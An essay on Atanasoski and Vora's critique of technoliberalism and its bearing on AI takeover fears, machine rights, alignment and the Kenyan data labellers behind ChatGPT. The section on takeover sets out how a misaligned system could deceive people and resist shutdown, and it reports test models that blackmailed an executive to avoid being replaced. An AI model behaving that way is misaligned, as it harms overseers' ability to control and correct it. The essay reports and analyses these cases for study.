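# Neda Atanasoski's critique of technoliberalism and the debate over AI safety and AI futures

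## Technoliberalism and the promise of a world without work

Neda Atanasoski is a feminist and critical race scholar at the University of Maryland who studies how ideas about technology carry older ideas about whose life and work count. With Kalindi Vora, who had earlier studied outsourced labour, she developed a critique of what they call technoliberalism, the belief that technology brings freedom and ends social difference. In their view, this belief hides continuing racial and gendered exploitation. Their book *Surrogate Humanity* (2019) sets out the critique at length and covers robots, drones, service apps and AI.

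Atanasoski hardly mentions AI safety by name in her work. The term refers to research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The critique is still relevant because people arguing about the future of AI usually speak of a single "humanity" that machines will either free or endanger, a notion she and Vora question. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers, their users or people in general intend or value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The neighbouring field of AI ethics deals with bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and other harms of AI to particular groups of people.

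Atanasoski came to technology from the study of war. Her first book, *Humanitarian Violence* (2013), examined American wars with humanitarian justifications, and she recalled in a podcast interview that part of the research was about the early marketing of drones as a humanitarian technology (Mackereth, *Neda Atanasoski on AI, Racial Capitalism and Labour*). She was then teaching at the University of California, Santa Cruz, close enough to Silicon Valley to watch the boom of the early 2010s make poverty and inequality worse, as she told Weiss (2024) in *Finding the Humanity in AI*. She now chairs the University of Maryland's Harriet Tubman Department of Women, Gender and Sexuality Studies and is associate director of education at the university's AI institute (AIM, *Neda Atanasoski*). In 2024 she was coordinating new undergraduate degrees in AI, and in June 2026 the university announced two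 (University of Maryland, *UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI*).

### Three wordings of one idea

Atanasoski and Vora have defined technoliberalism more than once, and their definitions differ in substance. Schnepf (2021), in *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, a long review of their book, quotes the definition from its first chapter. According to that definition, technoliberalism is the ideology that technology advances human freedom and a "postracial futurity" by promising a postlabor world, in which people have left racial and all other social differences behind. A postlabor world is an imagined future in which machines do the necessary work and people are free for creative activity.

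In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, an article published in the journal *Spheres* a year after the book, Atanasoski and Vora (2020) describe technoliberalism as an "investment" in visions of the future that leave today's economy, social life and idea of the person unchanged. Later in the article, they call it "the political alibi of present-day racial capitalism". The term "racial capitalism" expresses the view that capitalism has always depended on ranking people by race and on paying or dispossessing them accordingly.

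The book's wording describes a belief, so one can ask whether a given person holds it. "Investment" describes an effect, so the term would apply even to a futurist who never thought about race, as long as the future they propose keeps today's arrangements in place. Calling technoliberalism an "alibi" implies that somebody benefits from a cover story. Few technologists say that automation will end racism, so to bring the book's charge against them, Atanasoski and Vora have to attribute that belief to them as an unstated assumption. The *Spheres* wordings don't require this step, but they make the charge much easier to bring against anyone.

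### Why "surrogate" and not "substitute"

The definition rests on a claim about what a free person is. Liberal political thought starts from the liberal subject, an autonomous individual with rights, and treats that figure as humanity in general. Atanasoski and Vora reverse the usual picture, in which the individual comes first and then hires, buys or builds help. They call the result the surrogate human effect.

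Atanasoski and Vora start from the work of Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery and its aftermath. Hartman describes how the enslaved person's body stood in for the master's, and how the master's freedom was defined against the enslaved person's captivity. To be free meant not being held captive and not having to do the enslaved person's work. Atanasoski and Vora generalise from this, writing in a passage that Schnepf quotes that the freedom of the fully human person "cannot come to be" without the unfreedom of someone less than human. Their first *Surrogate Humanity*, a 2015 article in the journal *Catalyst* that shares its main title with their later book, names servants, slaves, wives and, later, industrial service workers as the people who have filled the lower position.

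Machines are the latest in that line. A robot vacuum cleaner or voice assistant does work that a maid or secretary once did, and the owner's sense of being a person with better things to do depends on someone or something else doing it.

A substitute takes over a task without changing anyone else. If a robot simply substitutes for a cleaner, the householder pays less for cleaning but is otherwise the same. A surrogate, as Schnepf explains, stands in a relation that makes the other party what it is. In the book's words, "the liberal subject is an effect of the surrogate relation". If this is right, replacing the cleaner with a robot changes who or what does the cleaning but keeps the rule that cleaning is beneath a full person, and anyone who still has to clean for a living is given the same low status.

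In the *Catalyst* article, Atanasoski and Vora call such work racialized because it supports an idea of freedom and leisure that grew out of empire. They explicitly do not mean that only black, brown or Asian people do it, so the term can also cover the work of a white courier.

The historical half of this claim is hard to dispute, since the Enlightenment gentleman did have servants, a wife and quite often a stake in slavery. But such cases, however many, do not establish that one person's freedom must always rest on another's unfreedom. Automation promises an exception, a freedom that rests on machines with nobody inside them, so much of the argument depends on whether there is somebody inside them.

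### Rifkin, Alfred and Mechanical Turk

The *Catalyst* article examines that promise through *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014), a book by Jeremy Rifkin, an American social theorist and adviser to European leaders. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. It is almost nothing for a digital file, and Rifkin expected 3D printing and networked machines to make it similarly low in much of the physical economy. Goods would be nearly free, little profit would remain, and automation would release hundreds of millions of people from wage labour into what he called a Collaborative Commons, a social economy of sharing and open-source making.

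Atanasoski and Vora look at who appears in Rifkin's examples. Rifkin reports that a Philips electronics factory in the Netherlands, with 128 robot arms, matched the output of the company's Chinese plant with a tenth of the workers. He also repeats a joke by Terry Gou, the head of the manufacturer Foxconn, that he would prefer a million robots to his million employees because humans are animals too and managing a million animals gave him a headache. The people replaced by machines in these stories work in China, India and Mexico. The "makers" whose new consciousness Rifkin celebrates are mostly in the cities of the industrialised North, although he also mentions 3D-printing workshops opening in poorer countries. Atanasoski and Vora conclude that Rifkin has divided humanity along colonial lines into two species, one creative and one replaceable.

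Atanasoski and Vora also object to Rifkin's order of events. Rifkin expects new machines to end capitalism and a new kind of human being to follow. They side instead with Frantz Fanon, the theorist of decolonisation, who held that colonised people first remake what counts as human, through revolution, and that the economy changes as a result. In their view, the old ranking of people will absorb any technology that does not change it.

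Atanasoski and Vora's most concrete evidence comes from two services that were operating when they wrote. Alfred, which won a start-up competition in 2014, looked after a subscriber's household for $99 a month. While the subscriber was out, a worker collected the keys, bought groceries, took in the dry cleaning and managed other workers from apps such as Handy and TaskRabbit. Each worker was called "Alfred", so subscribers didn't need to learn their real names. The company described the service as "automatic" and promised that it would run in the background. Sarah Kessler, a journalist who tried it, worried beforehand about unfair labour practices but accepted a free trial because coming home to finished errands "sounds amazing". The founders, two professional women, traced the idea to a late-night meeting in the laundry room of their building. Atanasoski and Vora read this story as including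 women among the people who deserve free time, on the condition that someone else does the housework.

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where employers post small jobs, such as classifying pornographic images or linking similar products in an online shop, each with a price, and a worldwide pool of workers takes them up. Amazon's slogan for it was "artificial artificial intelligence". Jeff Bezos called it "humans-as-a-service". From the employer's side the work arrives like the output of a program. Atanasoski and Vora set beside it the moderators who clean up social media from the Philippines, where, according to a 2014 report by Adrian Chen that they cite, a veteran might make less in a day than a newly hired American moderator could make in an hour. (Low-paid workers later filtered training data for ChatGPT in much the same way.)

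This evidence is strong against Rifkin's picture as it stood in 2014. Companies were selling freedom from drudgery as automation while hidden workers did the drudgery. But Alfred was one small start-up, and employers turned to Mechanical Turk when they had no time to write an algorithm. A defender of Rifkin could argue that the hidden workers were needed only until the software was ready. Machine-learning models now routinely do some of their work, such as sorting images and matching products.

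Atanasoski offers a partial answer to this in the interview with Mackereth. She cites Curtis Marez's history *Farm Worker Futurism* on the American agribusiness fairs of the early twentieth century, which celebrated machines that were supposed to soon replace Mexican immigrant farmworkers. Mechanisation instead increased the demand for deskilled workers to labour alongside the machines. She also recalls a billboard on the way to San Francisco on which a delivery company, with a picture of a little robot, explained that self-delivering food was still in beta and that people should meanwhile use its app, which relied on human couriers. Her examples show that supposedly temporary human labour can last a very long time, though they can't show that it always will.

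### Generative AI as a test

Since 2019, machines have taken on work that nobody calls drudgery. This should be a problem for Atanasoski and Vora, whose argument relies heavily on which jobs people expect machines to take. In a 2019 essay on the philosopher Achille Mbembe in *BAR Book Forum*, they complained that press reports on automation never explain why people imagine technology replacing "only tasks that are already degraded and racialized", which are seen as dull, repetitive and uncreative. Atanasoski gave Mackereth the example of a 2015 BBC online quiz called "Will a Robot Take Your Job?" She looked up her own job, university professor, and was not surprised to learn that a robot was very unlikely to replace her but highly likely to replace administrative assistants and bus drivers.

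The quiz is out of date. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and AI has since proved major theorems. It is hard to define creative intellectual work in a way that excludes all this. Most professors still have their jobs, but the idea that machines can't do their kind of thinking is no longer credible.

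The quiz was the BBC's forecast, though, and Atanasoski cited it as an example of the thinking she criticizes. If people rate jobs as irreplaceable because they are prestigious, their ratings should be wrong in roughly this way, so the forecast's failure partly supports her argument.

It helps less with the claim about what people imagine, which was already too sweeping when Atanasoski and Vora made it. Their main example, Rifkin, wrote in 2014 that machines were replacing labour in manufacturing, in services and in the "knowledge-and-entertainment sectors", a sentence they quote on their first page. Schnepf opens the review with a 2020 editorial by the literary scholar Wai Chee Dimock, who cited a prediction that people with graduate or professional degrees would be almost four times as exposed to AI as those with only a high-school education. Schnepf criticises Dimock on other grounds but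 does not address the awkward fact that, in this prominent vision of automation, the educated lose first.

Atanasoski told Mackereth that assumptions about which work is unrewarding shape what engineers set out to build. A more mundane explanation is that engineers automate whatever they can specify and check. For most of the history of industry the two explanations were hard to tell apart, since the jobs that were easiest to specify were often badly paid as well. Generative AI makes it possible to distinguish them. AI has reached the frontier of mathematics, where proofs have very high standing but a computer can check them line by line. People still tidy strangers' flats, which is low-status work but very hard to specify. On this evidence technical tractability predicts the order of automation better than social contempt does, and defenders of the theory should probably give up the claim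 that contempt determines which work is automated.

The core of the argument could survive that concession. The surrogate human effect concerns the relation between those who count as fully human and those who serve them, and it does not specify which tasks belong to each group. In the passage that Schnepf quotes, Atanasoski and Vora call the human "a moving target". Atanasoski told Mackereth something similar about chess, which was once thought the height of what an AI could do. If AI masters proof and programming as it did chess, the people at the top would probably redefine full humanity around something else, perhaps taste, judgement or giving orders, while ordinary programmers lost standing and pay.

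Mbembe's version may fit the present better than Atanasoski and Vora's. In their summary of his argument, the risks that early capitalism reserved for enslaved Africans are spreading to all subordinate people, a process he calls the "Becoming Black of the World". When professionals discover that they can be replaced, it looks more like this process than like a stable division between creative people and drudges. The comparison has limits, since a laid-off programmer is not a slave, and Mbembe had in mind people with far fewer resources.

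The share of US national income that goes to workers has been falling, with interruptions, since around 2000. Rifkin's readers might have hoped otherwise, since he expected technology to dissolve capitalism and spread its product around. The trend supports Atanasoski and Vora less than it appears to. It began long before generative AI, and any economist who thinks that machines shift income from workers to owners would have expected it without considering slavery. Evidence that the losses follow old divisions of race and gender would be needed to favour their account over this simpler one, and a national figure can't provide it.

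### Could anything count against it?

Schnepf lists the objects the book examines: a "mechanical servant" from Westinghouse, MIT's sociable robot Kismet, Amazon's Alexa, service apps, military drones, and sex robots. Schnepf writes that each one "affirms and further nuances" the theory and so shows how robust its explanatory power is. A sceptic will ask what kind of device could disconfirm the theory if both a drone and a talking speaker confirm it.

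The worry is more serious when opposite outcomes lead to the same verdict. Under this critique, Alfred's founders would have continued the old devaluation of women's work by doing their own laundry, and they passed that devaluation on to someone else by escaping it. Atanasoski told Mackereth that facial recognition misidentifies black and brown faces because its makers trained it on white male ones, and that correcting the error might only make the products better at policing black and brown people. Each point is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a developer with nothing to do that would count as an improvement. Hidden labour is also too easy to find. A washing machine has nobody inside it, but people assembled it and mined the metal, so a determined critic will always find a surrogate somewhere up the supply chain.

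One reply is that "surrogate", like "class", is a concept for interpreting cases, so it should be judged by whether it helps people notice things and can't be refuted by a single gadget. In 2015, when much writing on automation was about robots, it helped Atanasoski and Vora notice couriers and content moderators. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it does not justify the "cannot" in their claim about freedom.

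A better reply starts from Atanasoski's own answer when asked directly. She declines to call technologies good or bad, or biased or neutral, and asks which relations between people a technology encourages and which it makes difficult. The answer can vary. She granted to Mackereth that Cherry Home, a system that watches a house and alerts the user when someone falls or cries, meets a real shortage of affordable care, but argued that products like it crowd out any discussion of public provision. Atanasoski and Vora's book also includes exceptions, such as Kelly Dobson's *Machine Therapy*, in which machines make demands on people instead of soothing them, and the IOCOSE group's *Drone Selfies*, in which surveillance drones photograph themselves. Both are art projects, however, and an exception that anybody could buy, or work for, would do more to answer the sceptic.

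A counterexample would be a technology that does low-status work, needs no comparable hidden workforce to keep it running, and leaves the people who used to do the work with better pay and more respect than before. This test is a reconstruction, not one that Atanasoski and Vora propose. If such cases were common, the claim that automation preserves the old ranking would be false, whatever one thought of the concept. For generative AI, the place to start looking would be the wages and working conditions of cleaners, couriers and moderators, compared with those of the programmers whose work the models now do.

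## The fear of machine takeover

Rifkin looked forward to machines making human labour unnecessary, but other people fear that machines will make humans themselves unnecessary, or kill them. In their joint work, Atanasoski and Vora refer to human extinction by AI most clearly in one sentence of their 2015 *Catalyst* article, where they mention the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human species.

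The sentence comes at the end of a passage on unemployment. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", which arises when machines displace workers faster than anyone finds new uses for them. Keynes thought it a passing phase. Atanasoski and Vora reply that only people who have not already been marked as surplus fear unemployment, and that empire had marked some populations this way long before. Their example, in a footnote, is Thomas Malthus, an economist who studied population and taught at the East India Company's college in England. By their account, Malthus promoted the idea that India produced a surplus of people from which colonisers could profit, and this contributed to a view of Indian workers as numerous and easy to replace. They argue that empire made it possible to think of human beings as surplus, and that "modern man" later began to fear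 the same fate. They suggest that "we might think of this as the longer historical context" for Hawking's fear.

This claim is about where an idea came from. Atanasoski and Vora do not say that Hawking was wrong or discuss what an AI might do. They move quickly from unemployment to extinction, although people can lose their jobs and survive, and Malthus's surplus Indians were worth money to the Company. Hawking's own words would have helped them connect the two. He told the BBC in December 2014 that an advanced AI would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be "superseded", a word people usually use for an outdated machine or a redundant trade.

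### How the servant becomes a killer

The same article begins to explain why people imagine the end as a revolt. It draws on Despina Kakoudaki, a scholar of literature and film, who describes the twentieth-century robot as a slave nobody has to feel guilty about, because it can't strike, join a union or have any opinion of its position. Frightening stories about machines reverse that expectation. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up against the people who use them. Kakoudaki thinks such stories were mainly about the fear that audiences in an industrial age had of becoming tools themselves.

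In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, Atanasoski and Vora break the revolt plot into steps. They begin with the Marxist philosopher George Caffentzis, who holds that human labour differs from a machine's because workers can refuse to do it. A robot that refused to work would be refusing to be property. In fiction, robots refuse when they become conscious.

Atanasoski and Vora first discuss the television series *Humans*, whose robots, called synths, clean houses, look after children and work in brothels. Niska, a synth in a brothel, kills a customer who asks her to act young and frightened. She escapes and later attacks people at a club where customers pay to beat synths to pieces. In the second season she gives herself up for trial, but a court can try only a person, so the authorities test whether she feels pain, love and joy. Atanasoski and Vora object to the terms of this test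 because, if Niska passes, she gains individual rights in a society she had no part in making, while the other synths go on working in it.

Their second case, the film *Ex Machina* (2014), is less hopeful. Nathan, a technology billionaire, invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava can pass for human. Caleb falls in love with her, learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory, and arranges her escape. Nathan reveals that he designed Ava around Caleb's desires and that she gave him the proof he wanted by deceiving Caleb. Ava then kills Nathan, covers herself in skin from discarded robots, and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Atanasoski and Vora contrast Ava, who does not want acceptance from human society, with Frankenstein's monster, who wanted his maker to accept him.

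They conclude that these stories express a fear of losing both lives and human "mastery over the world", a phrase from the critic Peter Suderman. They see this mastery as colonial. In their view, "the human" still resembles an imperial ruler, and the robot's violence reflects the violence that people had already used to build that ruler's world.

Atanasoski and Vora think the robot story leaves little room for a boycott, a strike or a revolution that builds something new, because it ends in either individual rights or the destruction of the human world. Their example is *Westworld*, a series set in a theme park staffed by robots. The robots rebel, but Ford, the park's founder, scripts the rebellion and gives the robot Dolores the gun she uses to shoot the park's directors. Atanasoski and Vora follow the critic Aaron Bady, who compares Ford to Lincoln and contrasts the series, in which the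 master grants freedom, with W. E. B. Du Bois's history of the Civil War, in which enslaved people won their own freedom through a mass strike. For alternatives, Atanasoski and Vora turn to feminist and Afrofuturist fiction, quoting the novelist Nalo Hopkinson, who wants to use the master's tools to "build me a house of my own".

They overstate the pattern. They write that the sex robot who becomes conscious "always kills the maker", but Niska's first victim is a customer. Collective action is also more common in these stories than they allow. By their own account, Maeve, another *Westworld* robot, raises an army of discarded robots. In *Ex Machina* a second robot, Kyoko, stabs Nathan before Ava does, which they leave out of their summary, and the uprising in *R.U.R.* is organised. Their point about the endings is stronger. The robots in *R.U.R.* act together and then exterminate nearly everyone,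 so even that play ends without a settlement between people and machines.

### Killer robots and the campaign to ban them

Chapter 6 of Atanasoski and Vora's book, "Killer Robots: Feeling Human in the Field of War", extends the argument from fiction to weapons. Schnepf summarises it as the claim that the specter of killer robots has made the liberal subject seem the natural model of a human being. On one reading, if a killer robot is horrifying because it kills without feeling, then a soldier who kills with feeling comes to represent humanity, and the people whom either of them kills are overlooked.

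In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl retell an anecdote about a US Army test in Arizona, where a robot cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test as "inhumane". Other American soldiers gave a destroyed robot a funeral with a 21-gun salute. Hoijtink and Tröstl contrast this tenderness with the indifference to local civilians in remote warfare. They also report that Atanasoski and Vora saw potential for criticism in a 2015 letter by four former drone operators, who denounced a culture "callous to the death of children and other innocents". In their book, Atanasoski and Vora therefore examine who benefits from soldiers' feelings without dismissing those feelings.

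Speaking alone to Mackereth, Atanasoski said that campaigns such as those to ban sex robots and killer robots risk treating a technology as having an essence, a single function that causes the problem by itself. She would look instead at how people use it. Her detailed criticism concerned only the sex-robot campaign. In her view, it speaks of women in general as "programmable property", which borrows the history of slavery on behalf of white women, and it singles out Japan and China as the places such robots come from.

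According to the *Campaigners Kit* (2020), seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 to secure a pre-emptive ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A month later one of the founders, Human Rights Watch (2012), argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did, which would weaken the law's power to deter. The first argument relies on an idea of the humane soldier, much as Atanasoski and Vora suspect, but the second depends instead on whether a court can find someone to punish.

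The campaign's definition also describes a relation between people and a weapon, in which no person chooses the target. A government can ban a weapon because of what armies predictably do with it, without believing that the weapon has an essence. Some opponents go further. In reply to Heller's defence of autonomous weapons, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Schwarz and Renic call the machines "intrinsically evil as instruments of killing", and Atanasoski's objection applies directly to that phrase. But they also deny that critics idealise human soldiers, and they insist on judging weapons by what they do in use. Their example is Project Maven, an American targeting system in which an officer formally makes each decision but can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour by repeatedly accepting the machine's suggestions.

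The two sides agree on more than her remark suggests. Atanasoski told Mackereth that drones let people speak of "targets" and "collateral damage" when they mean human beings. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes a 2024 warning from the campaign that remote weapons "dehumanize" people and reduce them "to data points".

### What the origin of a fear can show

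Even if Atanasoski and Vora are right that people find a robot uprising easy to imagine because of their culture's long memory of slavery and empire, a takeover could still happen. Slaveholders in the French colony of Saint-Domingue feared revolt because they were slaveholders, and in 1791 the people they had enslaved did revolt. The history of empire may even support Hawking's warning, since it includes many peoples who lost control of their future to better-armed strangers. In a 2010 television series, Hawking himself compared a visit from aliens to the arrival of Columbus, which went badly for Native Americans.

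Knowing where a fear came from is more useful when the fear has little other support. Someone who in 2014 found machine takeover plausible mainly because the films were vivid had good reason to trust that feeling less after reading Atanasoski and Vora. The fear's origins have much less bearing on an argument that doesn't rely on the plot of the films.

AI safety researchers have an argument for fearing takeover that does not depend on machines being conscious. A developer trains a very capable system, and the system ends up pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. Whatever the goal is, the system can usually pursue it better if it has more resources, if nobody switches it off, and if the people who might interfere do not know what it is doing. A system that plans well could therefore deceive people and resist control without resenting anyone or wanting to be free. The plot that Atanasoski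 and Vora analyse starts with consciousness, so their analysis does not address this argument.

Atanasoski and Vora come close to the safety concern in their reading of Ava. They find it "profoundly unsettling" that robots able to think might have no empathy for humans, even for those who treated them as persons. By their account, Ava cannot love Caleb, persuades him that she does, and abandons him once she escapes. She could do all of this without an inner life. Atanasoski and Vora take it as a sign of anxiety about mastery, while a safety researcher would recognise a capable system that models people accurately and doesn't care what happens to them.

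Researchers have since seen models behave somewhat like this in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic (2025) gave models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. When a model learned that it was about to be replaced, it sometimes blackmailed the executive responsible. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before they did it.

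The experiment was far from a takeover, since the people and companies were invented and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. Still, it is a kind of evidence that Hawking didn't have in 2014, and the models' behavior can be explained without a story about a slave who wakes up.

Atanasoski and Vora's best defence is that they are asking what takeover stories hide, rather than estimating how likely a takeover is. On this reading, their answer could be right even if the danger were certain. A story in which humanity loses control implies that humanity had it, but Malthus's Indian labourers did not, and neither do the people whom Maven's users approve as targets. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) similarly argues that fear of killer robots has obscured how corporate software is taking over military judgement while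 officers keep just enough formal control to deflect responsibility. Whether talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harm is a separate dispute.

A reader of Atanasoski and Vora could take the same approach to the blackmail experiments. They could point out that the word "blackmail" puts the fault in the machine, and ask who decides to give a model like this access to a real company's email and whether the people who work there have any say. Those are good questions, and safety researchers can ask them too. But if the critique is only about what the stories hide, as this defence holds, it gives nobody a reason to worry less about takeover, and the Hawking passage can't be used to dismiss the risk.

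### Rights for machines

The charge of mastery fits safety research in one respect. Safety researchers want systems to stay under human control, and a capable servant that never refuses is very close to Kakoudaki's guilt-free slave. This arrangement can't wrong a system that has no experiences, but if the system does have them, the obvious remedy is to give it some protection or even rights.

Atanasoski and Vora doubt that remedy. In the *Spheres* article they write that bringing machines into the moral community by recognising their consciousness "merely extends the liberal juridical structure of rights and recognition" into the future. In their view, the machine has to prove that it resembles the people in charge, who then admit it to an unchanged order as one more liberal subject. With Mackereth, Atanasoski mentioned rights for conscious machines only in passing and called them "a separate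 kind of question".

Technology companies now disagree about this in public. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, while saying it was highly uncertain whether the models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sees no evidence that today's AIs are conscious. In a 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, he warned that systems that merely seem conscious will lead people to campaign for AI rights, and urged companies not to build them.

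Atanasoski and Vora published the *Spheres* article five years before this disagreement and wrote about fictional robots, so applying it here is an inference, but they would probably object to something on both sides. Anthropic's measure resembles Ford's gift in *Westworld* in that the owner grants the protection and can withdraw it, while continuing to sell the model's work. Suleyman wants an AI that serves people and never seems to be a person, which comes close to making Kakoudaki's robot a design goal. But the article's critique would be of little use to a machine that could in fact suffer. Such a machine would benefit from a way out of abusive conversations, even one granted by an owner, just as people benefited from legal emancipation even though they still faced exploitation afterwards.

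The comparison with enslaved people may be the weak point. At a Cambridge discussion of Atanasoski and Vora's book in 2021, discussant Jenny Carla Moran asked what problems might arise from using "the lens of the Other" to analyse an object. If today's models feel nothing, the comparison treats a product like an oppressed person. If they do feel something, nobody yet knows whether they would want anything like what enslaved people wanted, and we cannot learn that from the films.

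## Aligning AI with human values, and the question of which humans

People who work on alignment often say that AI should follow "human values". The phrase leaves open whose values a system should follow when people disagree, and a company can make some progress on that by consulting more people. It also leaves open who counts as human, the question that runs through Atanasoski's work. Consultation can't settle that question, because whoever organises it has already decided whom to ask and who will do the low-paid work in the background.

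How Atanasoski's critique applies to alignment must largely be inferred from what she said about facial recognition, feminist AI and judging technologies by the relations they encourage. She came closest to the subject in 2024, when she brought up the Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

### What fixing the bias fixes

Atanasoski told Mackereth that calling facial recognition's errors a "bias" implies that correcting them is the solution. She doubted that anyone should want the corrected software, which she worried might only improve the policing of black and brown people.

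The argument needs a qualification, because mistakes hurt people too. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his photograph to video of a shop theft. Better software might have spared him the arrest, but whether the police should run such searches is a separate question. Software that recognizes dark-skinned faces more reliably benefits a dark-skinned person unlocking their own phone, but in a network of police cameras it mainly benefits whoever operates the cameras. Atanasoski's advice to judge technologies by relations is useful here because the two cases differ only in who uses the software on whom.

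Like a more accurate system, an AI system that does exactly what its operator intends is a better tool for the operator but may harm the people the operator watches or employs. Safety researchers call this problem misuse and usually treat it separately from alignment. Atanasoski's argument gives a reason to be wary of that separation, because a company that advertises a system as "aligned" encourages people to stop asking whom the system serves.

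Atanasoski and Vora titled their book's epilogue "Why There Is No Such Thing as a Feminist AI". Asked about the claim on Mackereth's podcast, Atanasoski called it a provocation written "in a declarative mode". She said a feminist AI might mean, for example, a chatbot that no longer repeats sexist remarks it picked up from trolls, or a system that a feminist programmer wrote. Neither satisfied her, because the programming would still take place under capitalism. She thought too much of the feminist work on technology she had seen was "just corrective". She also distrusted the word "intelligence", which she said people have long reserved for educated, elite white men. She preferred to think of intelligence as a way of relating to others, but did not say what engineers would build if they did the same.

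The point about capitalism would hold up fairly well if "aligned" replaced "feminist". Training a model not to insult people, or hiring a more varied team to write its rules, doesn't change who owns the company or who its customers are. The doubts about intelligence have less force. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI already accepts that a more intelligent model won't find the right values on its own, since people disagree about what is right. A model's ability to break into a computer network also doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the history of the word "intelligence".

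### The Kenyan data workers

Atanasoski told Weiss that the usual proposals for ethical AI, hiring more women and people of colour as engineers and removing bias from data, are important but don't address a harder problem. She cited the news that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour "to scrub data sets to make ChatGPT less toxic". As long as profit is the main value behind design, she said, scrubbing data won't resolve inequities that come from racial, gendered and colonial economic relations.

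The news came from Perrigo's investigation for *Time*, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). OpenAI had trained GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, on an enormous quantity of internet text, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Nobody could clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI set out to build a second AI system to detect such material. From November 2021 the company sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose staff in Kenya read them and labelled the violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI trained the detector on these labels and built it into ChatGPT to stop toxic answers before they reached a user. OpenAI told Perrigo that the work also helped it remove toxic passages from training data, the use Atanasoski mentioned.

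About three dozen people did the labelling. Perrigo calculated from payslips and interviews that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Three workers said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed much of this. It said that the quota was 70 passages, that the top rate was $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover overheads and supervisors. Sama had cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early and long before Perrigo's article appeared, after trouble over a separate order for violent and sexual images. The labellers had mixed feelings about the cancellation, and one recalled telling managers that the job "was a way to provide for our families". Most of them moved to work that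 paid less, and others lost their jobs.

The case fits the surrogate human effect closely. Users got a chatbot suitable for the office because people in Nairobi had read the worst material first. One labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document. A safe chatbot depends on such moral judgements, but the labeller had no evident say over the categories. OpenAI told Perrigo that its mission was to make AI benefit "all of humanity". Atanasoski would presumably ask whether the labellers were among those meant to benefit or were treated as equipment.

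A simpler explanation is that Sama paid little because wages in Nairobi are low. The minimum wage for a receptionist there was $1.52 an hour at the time. This explains the pay well without any theory of the human. It is less helpful in explaining why OpenAI doesn't disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, or why a question like the labeller's could go unanswered, though commercial caution might be enough to explain the first and a backlog of messages the second.

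Conditions seem to have improved little since. AFP (2025) interviewed Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, who described zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them for an AI system, with no mental health support. In 2026 the association and a wage-research group surveyed 57 data workers for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). The women had earned an average of about 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and the men about 26,100. In 2021, a junior labeller on the OpenAI project earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings, before bonuses. The jobs and hours differ, but pay doesn't seem to have risen much.

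Most of the 57 earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover a self-employed worker's living and working costs, as calculated by WageIndicator. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The sample is small, and workers volunteered for it during mass layoffs, when Meta had just ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. Those layoffs complicate the idea that AI companies should stop using such labour, because workers who are spared the exposure also lose their income.

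Some data workers make the comparison with empire themselves. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* quotes a speaker at an association meeting in Nairobi who likened the AI companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company and said of the workers, "We are just products, part of their operation."

### Who the humans are in "human intent"

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect human agency, and act with care for people. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

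Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and "human" here refers to particular people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. If instructions conflict, the model follows the higher authority. In March, OpenAI had described the rules as a small set that no developer or user can override, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. Anyone on OpenAI's staff may propose an amendment, and a group from several departments approves the final text.

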